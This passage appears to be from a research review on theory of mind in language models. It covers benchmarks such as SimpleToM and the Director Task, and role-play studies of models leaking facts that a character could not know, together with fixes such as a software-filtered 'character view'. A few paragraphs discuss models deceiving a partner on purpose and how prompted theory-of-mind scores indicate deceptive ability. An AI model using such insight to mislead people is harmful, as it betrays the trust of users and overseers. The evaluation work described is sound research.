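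The hardest control to maintain is testing models on scenes that were not in their training data. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the study's purpose write the stories in August 2021, and tested models whose training data ended before September of that year. This worked for that study, but Ullman warned that any published set of tests, including his own, may end up in the training data of later models.

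FANToM has been public since 2023, so the models in Frei's test may have trained on it or on discussions of it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much this could help. They trained a small Google model, Flan-T5-XL, on some of FANToM's conversations and tested it on conversations about other topics. Its score on the two-answer belief question rose from 30.5 to 93.4, about the same as the students', and its strict score rose from 0.1 to 53.7. Training on similar material helped on both measures, though the strict score still showed a weakness that the belief question alone would have missed.

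Changing a test's names and topics is not enough. Pang and colleagues argue that tests need patterns quite unlike those in the published literature. In FANToM, people nearly always miss a fact because they left the room or had not yet arrived. An evaluator could write scenes in which someone stays but misses the fact because they are on the phone, or leaves but hears it from a neighbour. A model that only tracked who was in the room would then answer wrongly.

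## Testing whether a model acts on what another party does not know

If a friend asked Ruth what Colin knew, she could answer correctly that he had not heard about the tram. Ten minutes later she might still tell Colin that the file may turn up, as if he had heard. FANToM would not catch this mistake in a language model, because it tests models with direct questions about who knows what. A model asked "Does Kailey know what breed Linda's dog is?" does not have to work out for itself that Kailey's knowledge matters or which fact to check.

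That hint is missing when a user asks what Kailey is likely to buy for Linda's dog. The model has to infer that the answer depends on whether Kailey has heard about the breed, infer that she has not, and then predict what someone without that fact would do. If it misses the first step, it will answer from everything in its input, even if it would have answered the direct question correctly. Researchers therefore distinguish *explicit* theory of mind, which is saying what someone knows or believes, from *applied* theory of mind, which is using that knowledge to predict what they will do, judge what they did or choose one's own action.

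### Mary and the mouldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the two with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not say that Mary missed the mould, so the model has to know that people can't see inside a closed can. The model then answers a question at each of three levels.

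| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? | No |
| Behaviour | Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay for them |
| Judgement | Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers approved on every point. For example, the checkers had to agree that the person in the story was unlikely to notice the hidden fact and would act differently if aware of it.

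The ICLR 2026 version of the paper covers 21 models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the more recent models. Guessing would score about 50% at every level.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
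| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the person was unaware, yet it predicted the wrong action in more than a third of the stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called three out of four sensible actions unreasonable, and Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, did so nine times out of ten. Guessing cannot explain scores so far below 50%. The models judged Mary's action as if she knew about the mould they had read about.

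Every person in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the mental-state question would score 100. Stories with informed characters would have revealed this bias, but Gu and colleagues included none. The high scores on this question may therefore be inflated, which could explain part of the gap between the first two levels.

The judgement question has a different weakness, because "reasonable" could mean reasonable given what Mary knew or reasonable given the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none scored above 30 percent on any of them. They also gave 50 of the stories to people, whose answers were much more consistent across the three levels than GPT-5's, so most people evidently understood the question as intended.

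### The dog and the injured stranger

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, asked models only for the next action. In their example, Mark throws a stick into some trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls Rufus, who has not brought the stick back. The model must predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911.

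Mark doesn't know that anyone is hurt, so he will look for Rufus. A model is wrong if it picks the action Mark would take if he knew about the injury. Sally's story mentions both the basket and the box, which suggests that there are two views to keep apart. Mark's story lacks this clue because it describes one unchanging fact that he can't know about.

The test has 500 such items, averaging 93 words. Yang and colleagues based them on human-written stories in five genres. In each story, GPT-5 found or added a fact that the character could not know and wrote the two possible actions. Human annotators then checked the items and revised about 40 percent of them.

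Two people answered 92 percent correctly. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 69 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 67. GPT-5.4 scored 61 and GPT-4o 49, and the open models all scored between 47 and 57. Using a larger model or longer reasoning raised scores only slightly, if at all.

Yang and colleagues call most of these scores near-random, but a model could score 50 percent without guessing, by considering what the character knew in half of the stories and overlooking it in the rest. Their follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The scores hardly changed when models had to write their own prediction instead of choosing between two, so the hidden fact influenced about half of the predictions even when no option mentioned it.

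The human accuracy of 92 percent comes from two undergraduates who answered 50 questions each, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. An error of that size would not close the 23-point gap to Claude Opus 4.5. When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what the character knew, accuracy rose by 14.8 points on average, with the largest gain for GPT-5.4, and the best score reached 85 percent. The two undergraduates, who were not given this advice, probably still did better, but the remaining gap is small enough that it might disappear with a larger group of people.

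In a companion task, the model reads a longer story of about 600 words and must say whether a character acts on something they could not know. Half of the 1,000 stories contain such a plot hole. People were right 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 68 percent, while several models gave mostly the same answer regardless of the story. GPT-4o correctly accepted 92 percent of the stories without a plot hole but detected only 10 percent of the plot holes, and Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite tendency.

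### Picking the same word as a stranger

A model that predicts what Mark will do is still answering a question about someone else. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) made the model's own choice depend on what another player knew. In their game, players try to find a *Schelling point*, the option people pick when they must match someone they cannot talk to, because each expects the other to see it as the obvious choice.

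Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if both pick the same word. If one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, the words are "fabric", which suits the tailor, "scalpel", which suits the surgeon, "stitches", which suits both slightly less well, and "bicycle", which suits neither. The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, which the prompt tells them.

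| What the players know | Best word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It connects the two professions and favours neither |
| The tailor knows that the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can go only by their own profession, and the tailor should realise this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | Every other word depends on a profession that the other player may not share |

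When only the tailor is informed, the tailor has the harder job. A surgeon who thinks only about surgery will pick "scalpel", but the tailor has to reject both "fabric" and "stitches", because "stitches" looks like the natural link only to someone who knows both professions. In effect, the tailor has to choose as if it did not have the extra information.

Rocca and colleagues ran the game with 14 models, ten pairs of professions and three prompts. Players choosing at random would both choose the best word in one game out of 16, or about 6 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, both players chose it almost every time, whether one or both were informed. With most of the other models, both players chose it in fewer than half of the games when both were informed, and in about 20 to 30 percent when only one was. In most of the failures with one informed player, that player had chosen its own word or the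 shared one.

The models did worst when neither player knew anything about the other. With ordinary prompts, nearly all failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. When the prompt told players to think about what the other knew, most models succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. Usually at least one player picked the word for its own profession.

"Bicycle" is less obviously the right answer here than "scalpel" is when only the tailor is informed. A thoughtful player might prefer "stitches", because it goes with two other words on the list, and Rocca and colleagues had no human players to show what people would choose. Picking "fabric" is a mistake either way, since an unknown partner has no more reason to choose it than "scalpel". Each model also played only ten games for each combination of prompt and knowledge, so 20 percent means two games.

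The models' written reasoning suggests where they went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors in the failed games, though Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how well its labels agree with human ones. When only one player was informed, the most common errors were misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. One tailor wrote, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon", although the prompt said the surgeon did not know. When neither player was informed, players most often assumed that their own profession's word would stand out to everyone. One tailor decided that the other player was a tailor too.

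In many failed games, however, the model reasoned correctly about what everyone knew but still chose badly. Size made a clear difference. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 31 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), only the largest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, consistently kept its reasoning in line with the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to agree by luck on a word other than the best one, but only the most capable ones chose the best word more often as a result.

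### Following a director who sees less

People can also know what someone else sees and forget to use that knowledge. In the Director Task, which psychologists have used since 2000, a director asks a participant to move objects on shelves, and some slots have backs that hide their contents from the director. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a case in which the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. The participant reached for a roll of sticky tape in a slot hidden from the director.

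In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Prunty, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI models pictures of such shelves. When the director described an object by its position, o3 chose correctly about 97 percent of the time if no hidden object fitted the description, and 37 percent if one did. The models showed the same pattern when they read the shelves as text, so misreading the pictures was not the main cause of the errors. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), nine newer models identified which blocks the director could see in 71.3 percent of cases but moved the right block in only 12.0 percent. They moved the block that the director could not see in 77.8 percent. In a similar task, adults reached for the hidden object 24 percent of the time, and six-year-olds 52 percent.

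### Missing ability or missing attention

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps: the model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may work out the other person's view without connecting it to its own actions. The survey suggests that models apply what they know about minds only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem, and a story about a can of chips does not look like one.

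Gu and colleagues' experiments with prompts largely support this suggestion. In one of their stories, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Asked to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety because of the snake, and gave the same answer. The extra reasoning did not help because GPT-4o was still relying on what it knew. When prompted to consider what each person was aware of, it pointed out that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

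The table shows how often three models answered the judgement question correctly as Gu and colleagues gave them more help.

| Help in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| The same, with the model's own answer to the mental-state question | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

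With enough help these models could answer almost every question, so the stories were not too hard for them. But they did not take Mary's knowledge into account unless something in the prompt brought it up. Yang and colleagues found much the same with plot holes. Even when they highlighted both the hidden fact and the action that relied on it, the passage GPT-5.4 marked as faulty had an overlap of only 0.30 with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose to 0.61 when they also told the model to check what the characters could know. People reached 0.86 with the highlights alone.

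In every SimpleToM story and all 500 of Yang and colleagues' next-action items, the right answer is the one that fits an uninformed character. A prompt about what people are aware of could therefore raise scores just by making models assume ignorance too often. The plot-hole task is less open to this problem, because half of its stories have no plot hole and a model that called every story faulty would gain nothing overall. Accuracy there still rose by 12.6 points when the prompt mentioned what characters could know, so at least some of the improvement is genuine.

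*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 99.4 percent of SimpleToM's mental-state questions right but only 28.9 percent of its behaviour questions. One solved example from the same kind of scenario raised the behaviour score to 66.0 percent but lowered the judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. If the example had prompted the model to consider what the person in the scenario knew, both scores should have gone up. It seems more likely that the model copied something from the example that helped with behaviour questions but not with judgement questions.

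A wrong action can also mean that the model understood the request differently. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of a table with three or four numbered blocks. A partition hid the largest block from a director on the far side, who said "move the largest block". The models had to say which block they would move. In some prompts, they first had to say which blocks the director could see.

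Asking six GPT models first which blocks the director could see raised the share of replies that chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points, although the models mostly listed the director's blocks correctly. Without that question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7 percent of replies. Asking the models to count the blocks first made little difference. The question about the director's view also did little harm when the models had to say which block the director meant, instead of which one they would move.

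Guo and colleagues conclude that the first question changed how the models read the request. After dealing with the director's view separately, a model tended to take "the largest block" to mean the largest one it could see itself. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and meant only visible ones, fewer than 1 percent of replies gave a correct list but still chose the hidden block. Even without that sentence, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies after the question about what the director could see.

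In *Cross-Task Dissociation*, the same preliminary question had the opposite effect, raising correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 percent. GPT-5.5 was tested in both experiments. With the question, it went from no correct moves to ten out of twelve in this experiment, but became more likely to choose the hidden block in the other. An evaluator who asks about knowledge and action in the same prompt therefore also needs to ask the action question alone.

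However, some failures can't be misreadings. The Director Task and SimpleToM's judgement question leave some room for a second interpretation, because people sometimes refer to things they can't see, and an action can be reasonable in one sense but not in another. The story about Mark has only one interpretation, because he can't call an ambulance for someone he has not heard of. Errors in predicting next actions are therefore better evidence that models overlook what others do not know.

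For capable models, failing to consider what the observer knows explains more of the evidence than being unable to work it out. The smaller models in Rocca and colleagues' game often had both problems, since they contradicted the prompt about who knew what even while reasoning about it. A deceiver already has a reason to think about what the observer knows, so a capable model's scores when prompted to do so are probably the better guide to how well it could deceive on purpose. It would tend to slip when answering questions that seem unrelated to the secret.

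*EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents can coordinate on longer tasks in a simulated environment. Seven leading models correctly answered 45 percent of the questions about beliefs on the hard tasks, but none could complete those tasks reliably over three attempts. But an agent can fail these tasks through bad planning or poor communication even if it knows exactly what its partner believes.

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested deception more directly in *Belief Without Behavior*. They put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, and only one agent knew which box held money. That agent had to help or mislead the other through its movements, gaze, facial expressions and a few spoken answers. Telling it to take its partner's beliefs into account did not reliably change its behaviour. A few models gave clear signals, but their partners rarely acted on them. A hybrid program with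 a separate component for tracking beliefs did mislead its partner, so the task was possible. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

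## Measuring leaks when a model speaks for someone who knows less

A model is most at risk of leaking what it knows when its character has to answer an open question in their own words. In most of the tests so far, the model picked an answer, a word or a block, so the results give little idea of how often it would leak in conversation. Leaks in free speech are harder to count because a remark that matches the hidden fact may be a coincidence. If a character who hasn't been told where a mirror is hidden suggests looking in the basement, and it is there, the model may have used the fact or may just have named a likely hiding place.

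Zhang's role-play study, the source of the scene with the Spanish-speaking mechanics, distinguishes between the two possibilities by running every scene in two versions that hide different facts.

### Twin scenes and net use

In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented seaside district. Alex says, "The glove is in the church," and a marker in the scene's data shows that Mira can't hear it. Mira's companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location. The paired scene is identical except that Alex says, "The broom is in the stairwell."

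Playing Mira, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B told her companion that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church. In a second scene, where only Alex's words were different, it said she had heard him mention the broom in the stairwell. The model's reply must therefore have depended on words Mira could not hear.

For each reply, let *T* be 1 if the reply names the object or the place hidden in its own scene, and 0 if it names neither. Let *F* be 1 if the reply names the object or the place from the twin scene, and 0 otherwise. *Net use* is then

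net use = 100 × average of (*T* − *F*).

Suppose a model writes ten replies to scenes like the one about the glove. Seven name the true object or place, one names something from the twin scene, and two name neither. Net use is the share naming the truth minus the share naming something from the twin scene, or 70% − 10% = 60 percentage points.

The reply that named the twin's fact must have been a guess, since the model never saw that fact. Zhang rotates the objects and places so that each appears equally often, which makes a guess about as likely to name the true fact as the twin's. So one of the seven correct replies was probably a guess, which leaves six that used hidden information, although we can't tell which six. A character who always suggests looking in the church would score 100 in the church scene and −100 in its twin, for an average of zero.

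When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3 percent of replies named the hidden object or place by chance. Correcting for lucky guesses would matter more in a test where the secret is easy to guess, such as whether a colleague is in or out.

To measure permitted use, Zhang also runs each scene with the marker reversed, so that Mira can hear Alex, and calculates the share of replies that name the glove or the church.

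Two more questions, asked in separate calls, check for simpler explanations. One asks the model to translate the foreign sentence, because a model that can't read Spanish can't leak what the sentence means. The other shows the model the same scene and asks it, out of character, whether Mira could hear or understand what was said. A program scored the spoken replies by looking for twelve objects, twelve places and their synonyms. Two human annotators checked 790 replies and agreed with the program on 773 of the 782 they could label clearly.

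### Speech the character could not hear or understand

Zhang's first experiment used Kerry, Rogue and Panam, three characters from an existing role-playing game. In each scene, someone speaks near the character in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, none of which the character knows, or in English that the scene's data mark as inaudible. A companion who missed the speech then asks about it. Zhang ran 288 such scenes on 11 *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All had at most 40 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning.

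Net use was 66.7 points when the character did not know the language and 72.2 points when the character could not hear the speech. Every model scored above 45 in both cases. In one scene where the speech was marked as inaudible, Gemma-4-31B's character still reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

The scoring is generous, since naming either the object or the place counts as a leak. When Zhang required both, the two figures fell to 47.8 and 54.5, still about half of all replies. Net use also varied with the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what had been said, which implies that the character has something to report. It was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, although "no" would have been a complete answer.

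How the scene described the character's limits mattered too. The table gives average net use for five ways of doing this.

| Limit | How the scene states it | Net use |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot understand | A list of the languages the character speaks | 67 |
| Cannot understand | A marker on the speech saying that the character did not understand it | 45 |
| Cannot understand | The list, plus a sentence saying that the character does not speak this language | 34 |
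| Cannot hear | A marker on the speech saying that it was inaudible | 72 |
| Cannot hear | The marker, plus narration saying that the character could not hear | 46 |

With only the list of languages, the model has to infer that a character who speaks English and Japanese will not follow Spanish, so some leaks could come from a missed inference. The plain sentence removes the need for that inference, and six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69 with it. The table also doesn't show clearly whether models leak more unheard speech or more foreign speech. They leak more unheard speech when both kinds carry markers, but more foreign speech when a list gives the character's languages and narration says what the character can't hear.

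When asked directly whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87 percent of scenes. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood, so its leaks follow from misreading the scene. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often made the same mistake when a marker showed that the speech was inaudible. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than over all scenes.

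Sometimes a single reply contradicted itself. One character said of two people discussing an envelope, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Gu and colleagues found the same gap with Mary's mouldy chips, but here it appears in the model's own speech. The direct question prompts the model to take the character's limits into account, but the companion's question does not.

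Knowledge from training leaks in the same way. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had six models play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked whether the character would know of something outside the character's world, such as a modern concept for someone from an earlier century. They then asked a factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" among the options. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly said the character would not know in 86.9 percent of the first questions, but chose to decline only 45.2 percent of the factual ones. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0 and 64.4 percent.

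*CHARM* has no counterpart to permitted use. Declining was the right choice on every factual question, so a model could have scored 100 by refusing them all. This flaw could only have inflated the models' scores for holding back, which were still low. It leaves more doubt about the high scores on the direct questions, where the right answer was always "no".

### Hidden actions, private messages and where to search

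A character can miss something for reasons other than distance or language. Zhang's second experiment reduced each scene to one event and tested four ways a character could miss it, using invented characters that no model could know from training. The table gives the average net use across the 11 models.

| What the character missed | Net use |
|---|---|
| Speech the character could not hear | 74.7 |
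| Speech in a language the character did not know | 35.6 |
| An action the character could not see | 60.6 |
| A private message to someone else | 72.0 |

Results for a single model can vary widely across types of information, which the averages don't show. Mistral-Small-24B almost never leaked speech in an unknown language, yet it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies. A test limited to foreign speech would have missed those leaks. Gemma-4-12B scored 79 for private messages and 24 for hidden actions.

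Zhang also tested four of the models after four neutral exchanges about other things. Their net use was still between 51 and 71 points, depending on the kind of event, and for foreign speech it had risen by 15.6 points. The event stayed in the input throughout, so the models could not forget it as a person might.

Those four models also chose which of two places a character would search. When the hidden fact pointed to the first place instead of the second, characters were 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose the first. A character who did not know the fact would choose the first place equally often in both versions. No single choice looks like a leak, since the character has to search somewhere, but over many searches an observer would notice that the character found things too often.

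### Proprietary models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so Zhang could test those models only by sending them prompts. Zhang gave six of them the question that drew the most leaks from the open-weight models, which was about what had been said. Each was set to the lowest amount of reasoning its provider allows. The table gives their net use under four of the five descriptions above, along with that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model.

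| Model | Languages listed | Marked as not understood | Sentence added | Marked as inaudible | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
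| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six rarely leaked, while the 11 smaller models scored 82 and 87 on the same question. The permitted-use column shows that the five passed on nearly everything the character had heard and understood, so they were not avoiding leaks by refusing to talk. A language model can therefore keep its own knowledge separate from a character's, at least in short scenes.

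Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked in about a quarter of replies when it had only the list of languages, and in more than a third when it had the marker, an explicit statement that the character had not understood. The marker reduced leaks in most other models. Misreading the scene cannot explain most of Sonnet's leaks, because it answered the direct question correctly 96.5 percent of the time. Its leaks fell to 3.0 points when Zhang allowed it more reasoning.

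The comparison with the open-weight models is imperfect because the 11 smaller models ran with reasoning switched off, while reasoning can't be switched off in at least three of the proprietary models, including both Claude models. A little reasoning may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, since Sonnet also reasoned a little and was the one that leaked.

### When only the layout changes

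Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first experiment but at no more than 4 in early runs of the second. The scene's data marked the speech as inaudible in both. To find out why the results differed, Zhang took the prompts from the second experiment and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from the first. The parts were the general instructions to the model, the character's description, the layout of the scene's data and the companion's question.

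| Model | Original | Instructions | Character description | Layout | Question | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout changed. The layout had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but changing the character description moved it from 9 to 68 points. Both results held up on 96 new scenes, where Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 96 points. Neither model became more talkative in general, since both repeated audible speech in at least 80 percent of replies in every version.

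Gemini 3.1 Pro is the more worrying case for an evaluator. Each change that Zhang tried on it separately had no effect, but all four together took it to 21 points, so testing one change at a time would have missed the problem. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

These results limit what a test that finds no leaks can show. If a model leaks in none of 192 independent prompts, its true leak rate for prompts of that kind is probably below about 1.6 percent, but that bound covers only one way of writing the prompt. A developer who had tested Gemma-4-31B in the original format would have had good statistical evidence that it kept secrets, and could then have made it leak by reorganising a data file.

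Ordinary benchmarks are also sensitive to wording, although much less so. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered exam-style questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by rephrasing them. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63 percent of cases, but the accuracy of the strongest models fell only modestly. On average over four kinds of change, the worst version lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.6 points and GPT-5's by 5.1. A drop of that size could swap two neighbouring models on a leaderboard, whereas Gemma-4-31B went from leaking no secrets to leaking most of them.

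One possible reason for the difference is that the content of an exam question still points to the answer when the spacing changes. In a role-play scene, the secret is a good answer to the companion's question, and only a marker elsewhere in the input indicates that the model shouldn't use it. A change in layout may cause the model to miss that marker. An evaluator should therefore test several formats, including some that differ in more than one respect, and report both the highest and the average leak rate.

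### Writing as the scene's author

Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things that a character has failed to notice. A model trained on many novels has had much practice continuing scenes using information that the characters lack, and it may also use such information when asked to speak as one of them.

If so, a model should leak about equally whether it plays the character or writes the character's line as the scene's author. Zhang tested the 11 models on the same scenes both ways, and also asked them to describe the scenes as a narrator. The table shows the results for speech that the character could not understand or could not hear.

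| The model writes as | Not understood | Not heard | Permitted use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| The scene's author | 76 | 81 | 84 |
| A narrator | 95 | 97 | 98 |

The narrator's figures are a check, because a narrator is allowed to state the hidden fact and the models nearly always did. The author's and character's figures differed by only 6 points, as the explanation predicts.

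However, almost any other cause would produce the same result. A model that tends to answer questions with whatever relevant fact is in its input will do so both as a character and as an author. An author's view of the scene doesn't excuse the leak either, because a competent novelist would not let Mira repeat what she could not hear. The proprietary models were presumably trained on the same novels, and most of them did not leak. The habit may well have started with fiction, but Zhang did not examine the models' internals, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others.

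An older comparison also suggests that it is easier for models to write a conversation when they know both sides' private information. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared one model writing both sides of a conversation with two models each playing one person with private goals. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both weak by current standards, achieved the characters' goals more often when one model wrote everything. In haggling scenes, the single writer always brought the two sides to a deal, while separate players tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Training GPT-3.5 on dialogues written by a single model only slightly improved its play when information was private. The study measured success in conversation, not leaks, but its results give evaluators reason to treat a dialogue written by one model as poor evidence of how well two models would keep secrets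 from each other.

### Telling the model less

The simplest remedy is to add a rule to the prompt that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. In the comparison above, the rule lowered net use by about 20 points, from more than 80 to more than 60, and permitted use by 9 points.

Zhang got better results by asking the model to first list what the character can perceive and understand at that moment, then answer from that list. This cut net use by 65 percent on average and reduced permitted use by only 2 points. It worked when the list was right. Gemma-4-31B and three other models wrote clean lists and then leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech, and six models often listed unheard speech as something the character had heard. The prompt therefore moves the problem to the list, which someone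 can at least inspect.

Leaving the model out of the decision about what a character has access to works best. The game's software builds a version of the scene, which Zhang calls the *character view*, from its record of who can perceive what. This version keeps everything the character has access to and replaces the rest with whatever would remain observable. If Alex hides something out of sight, the model reads only that "Alex appears to put something away."

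The next table compares this with two weaker measures, a rule in the prompt and a request that the model filter the scene itself. It covers six open-weight models in the second experiment's scenes. Each cell gives net use, then permitted use.

| What the character missed | No help | Rule in the prompt | Model filters the scene | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57 / 90 | 34 / 93 | 48 / 94 | 0 / 89 |
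| Foreign speech | 31 / 92 | 32 / 96 | 2 / 63 | 0 / 88 |
| Hidden action | 46 / 79 | 27 / 97 | 22 / 82 | 0 / 81 |
| Private message | 57 / 94 | 31 / 97 | 5 / 53 | 0 / 91 |

Models that filtered the scene themselves fixed some leaks by removing too much. They removed foreign speech even when the character understood the language, and private messages even when the character had received them. When asked to filter a scene in which Casey speaks Japanese to someone who knows Japanese, Qwen3.8-27B returned only that Casey says something in Japanese.

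The character view brings leaks to zero, as expected, because a model can't repeat a sentence it never received. The more useful finding is that permitted use hardly changed. Deleting the hidden event altogether also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the observable part, such as Alex putting something away, in only 32 percent of replies, compared with every reply under the character view.

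Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that stating what a character does not know works better than hiding it from the model. Earlier methods had a model delete the events a character missed and answer from what was left, but the model sometimes deleted the wrong events. *PICTURE* instead has the model write out what the character does and does not know, then reason step by step. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on FANToM's false-belief questions to 58.1 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for the better of two deletion methods.

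The two results are compatible because the methods differ in whether the model or the software decides what to hide. Jeon and Lee improved on methods in which the model decided what to remove, which Zhang also found that models do badly. In the character view, the software decides from a correct record. Jeon and Lee also asked models questions about characters rather than having models speak for them. When Zhang's models spoke for characters, a plain statement of what the character lacked helped less, leaving net use at 34 points.

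A system built on novels supports the case for filtering outside the model. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tagged each fact in eight novels with the characters who could know it, so that a model playing Inspector Lestrade could look up only what Lestrade had access to. They then asked 4,386 questions, some that the character could answer and some that it should refuse. The table gives the percentage each system got right.

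| System | Answered when the character could know | Refused when the character could not |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the novel's facts | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary search of the novel | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| Search limited by the tags | 68.1 | 81.2 |
| The same, with tags assigned at random | 30.5 | 77.2 |

Random tags produced nearly as many correct refusals as the real ones, but only because the characters had lost access to much of what they should have known. The refusal score alone would therefore have overstated how well the random tags worked.

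In the first row, models given none of the novels' facts still answered most of the questions they should have refused. Some of those answers will have been guesses, but *Staying In Character* also warns that a model can supply such facts from training. This limits every method that filters the input, because a filter cannot remove what a model has already learned about Sherlock Holmes.

Developers already build the separation into software in other settings. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a version of the party game Werewolf, in which werewolves hide among the villagers. Only the game engine holds the full list of roles, and the code gives each player's model only what that player could see, without relying on instructions in the prompt. *CARE* (2026) does something similar for customer-service systems. The model playing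 the customer receives only the messages and pages that a real customer would see, and neither it nor the service agent can read the true state of the order.

Such designs need a record of who has access to what. Game engines and tests with simulated customers have one, but an assistant talking to a real person has no record of what that person has read. Giving the model only the character's view also doesn't make it better at withholding information, so evaluators who want to measure that ability have to leave the secret in the input.

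### Limits of the role-play study

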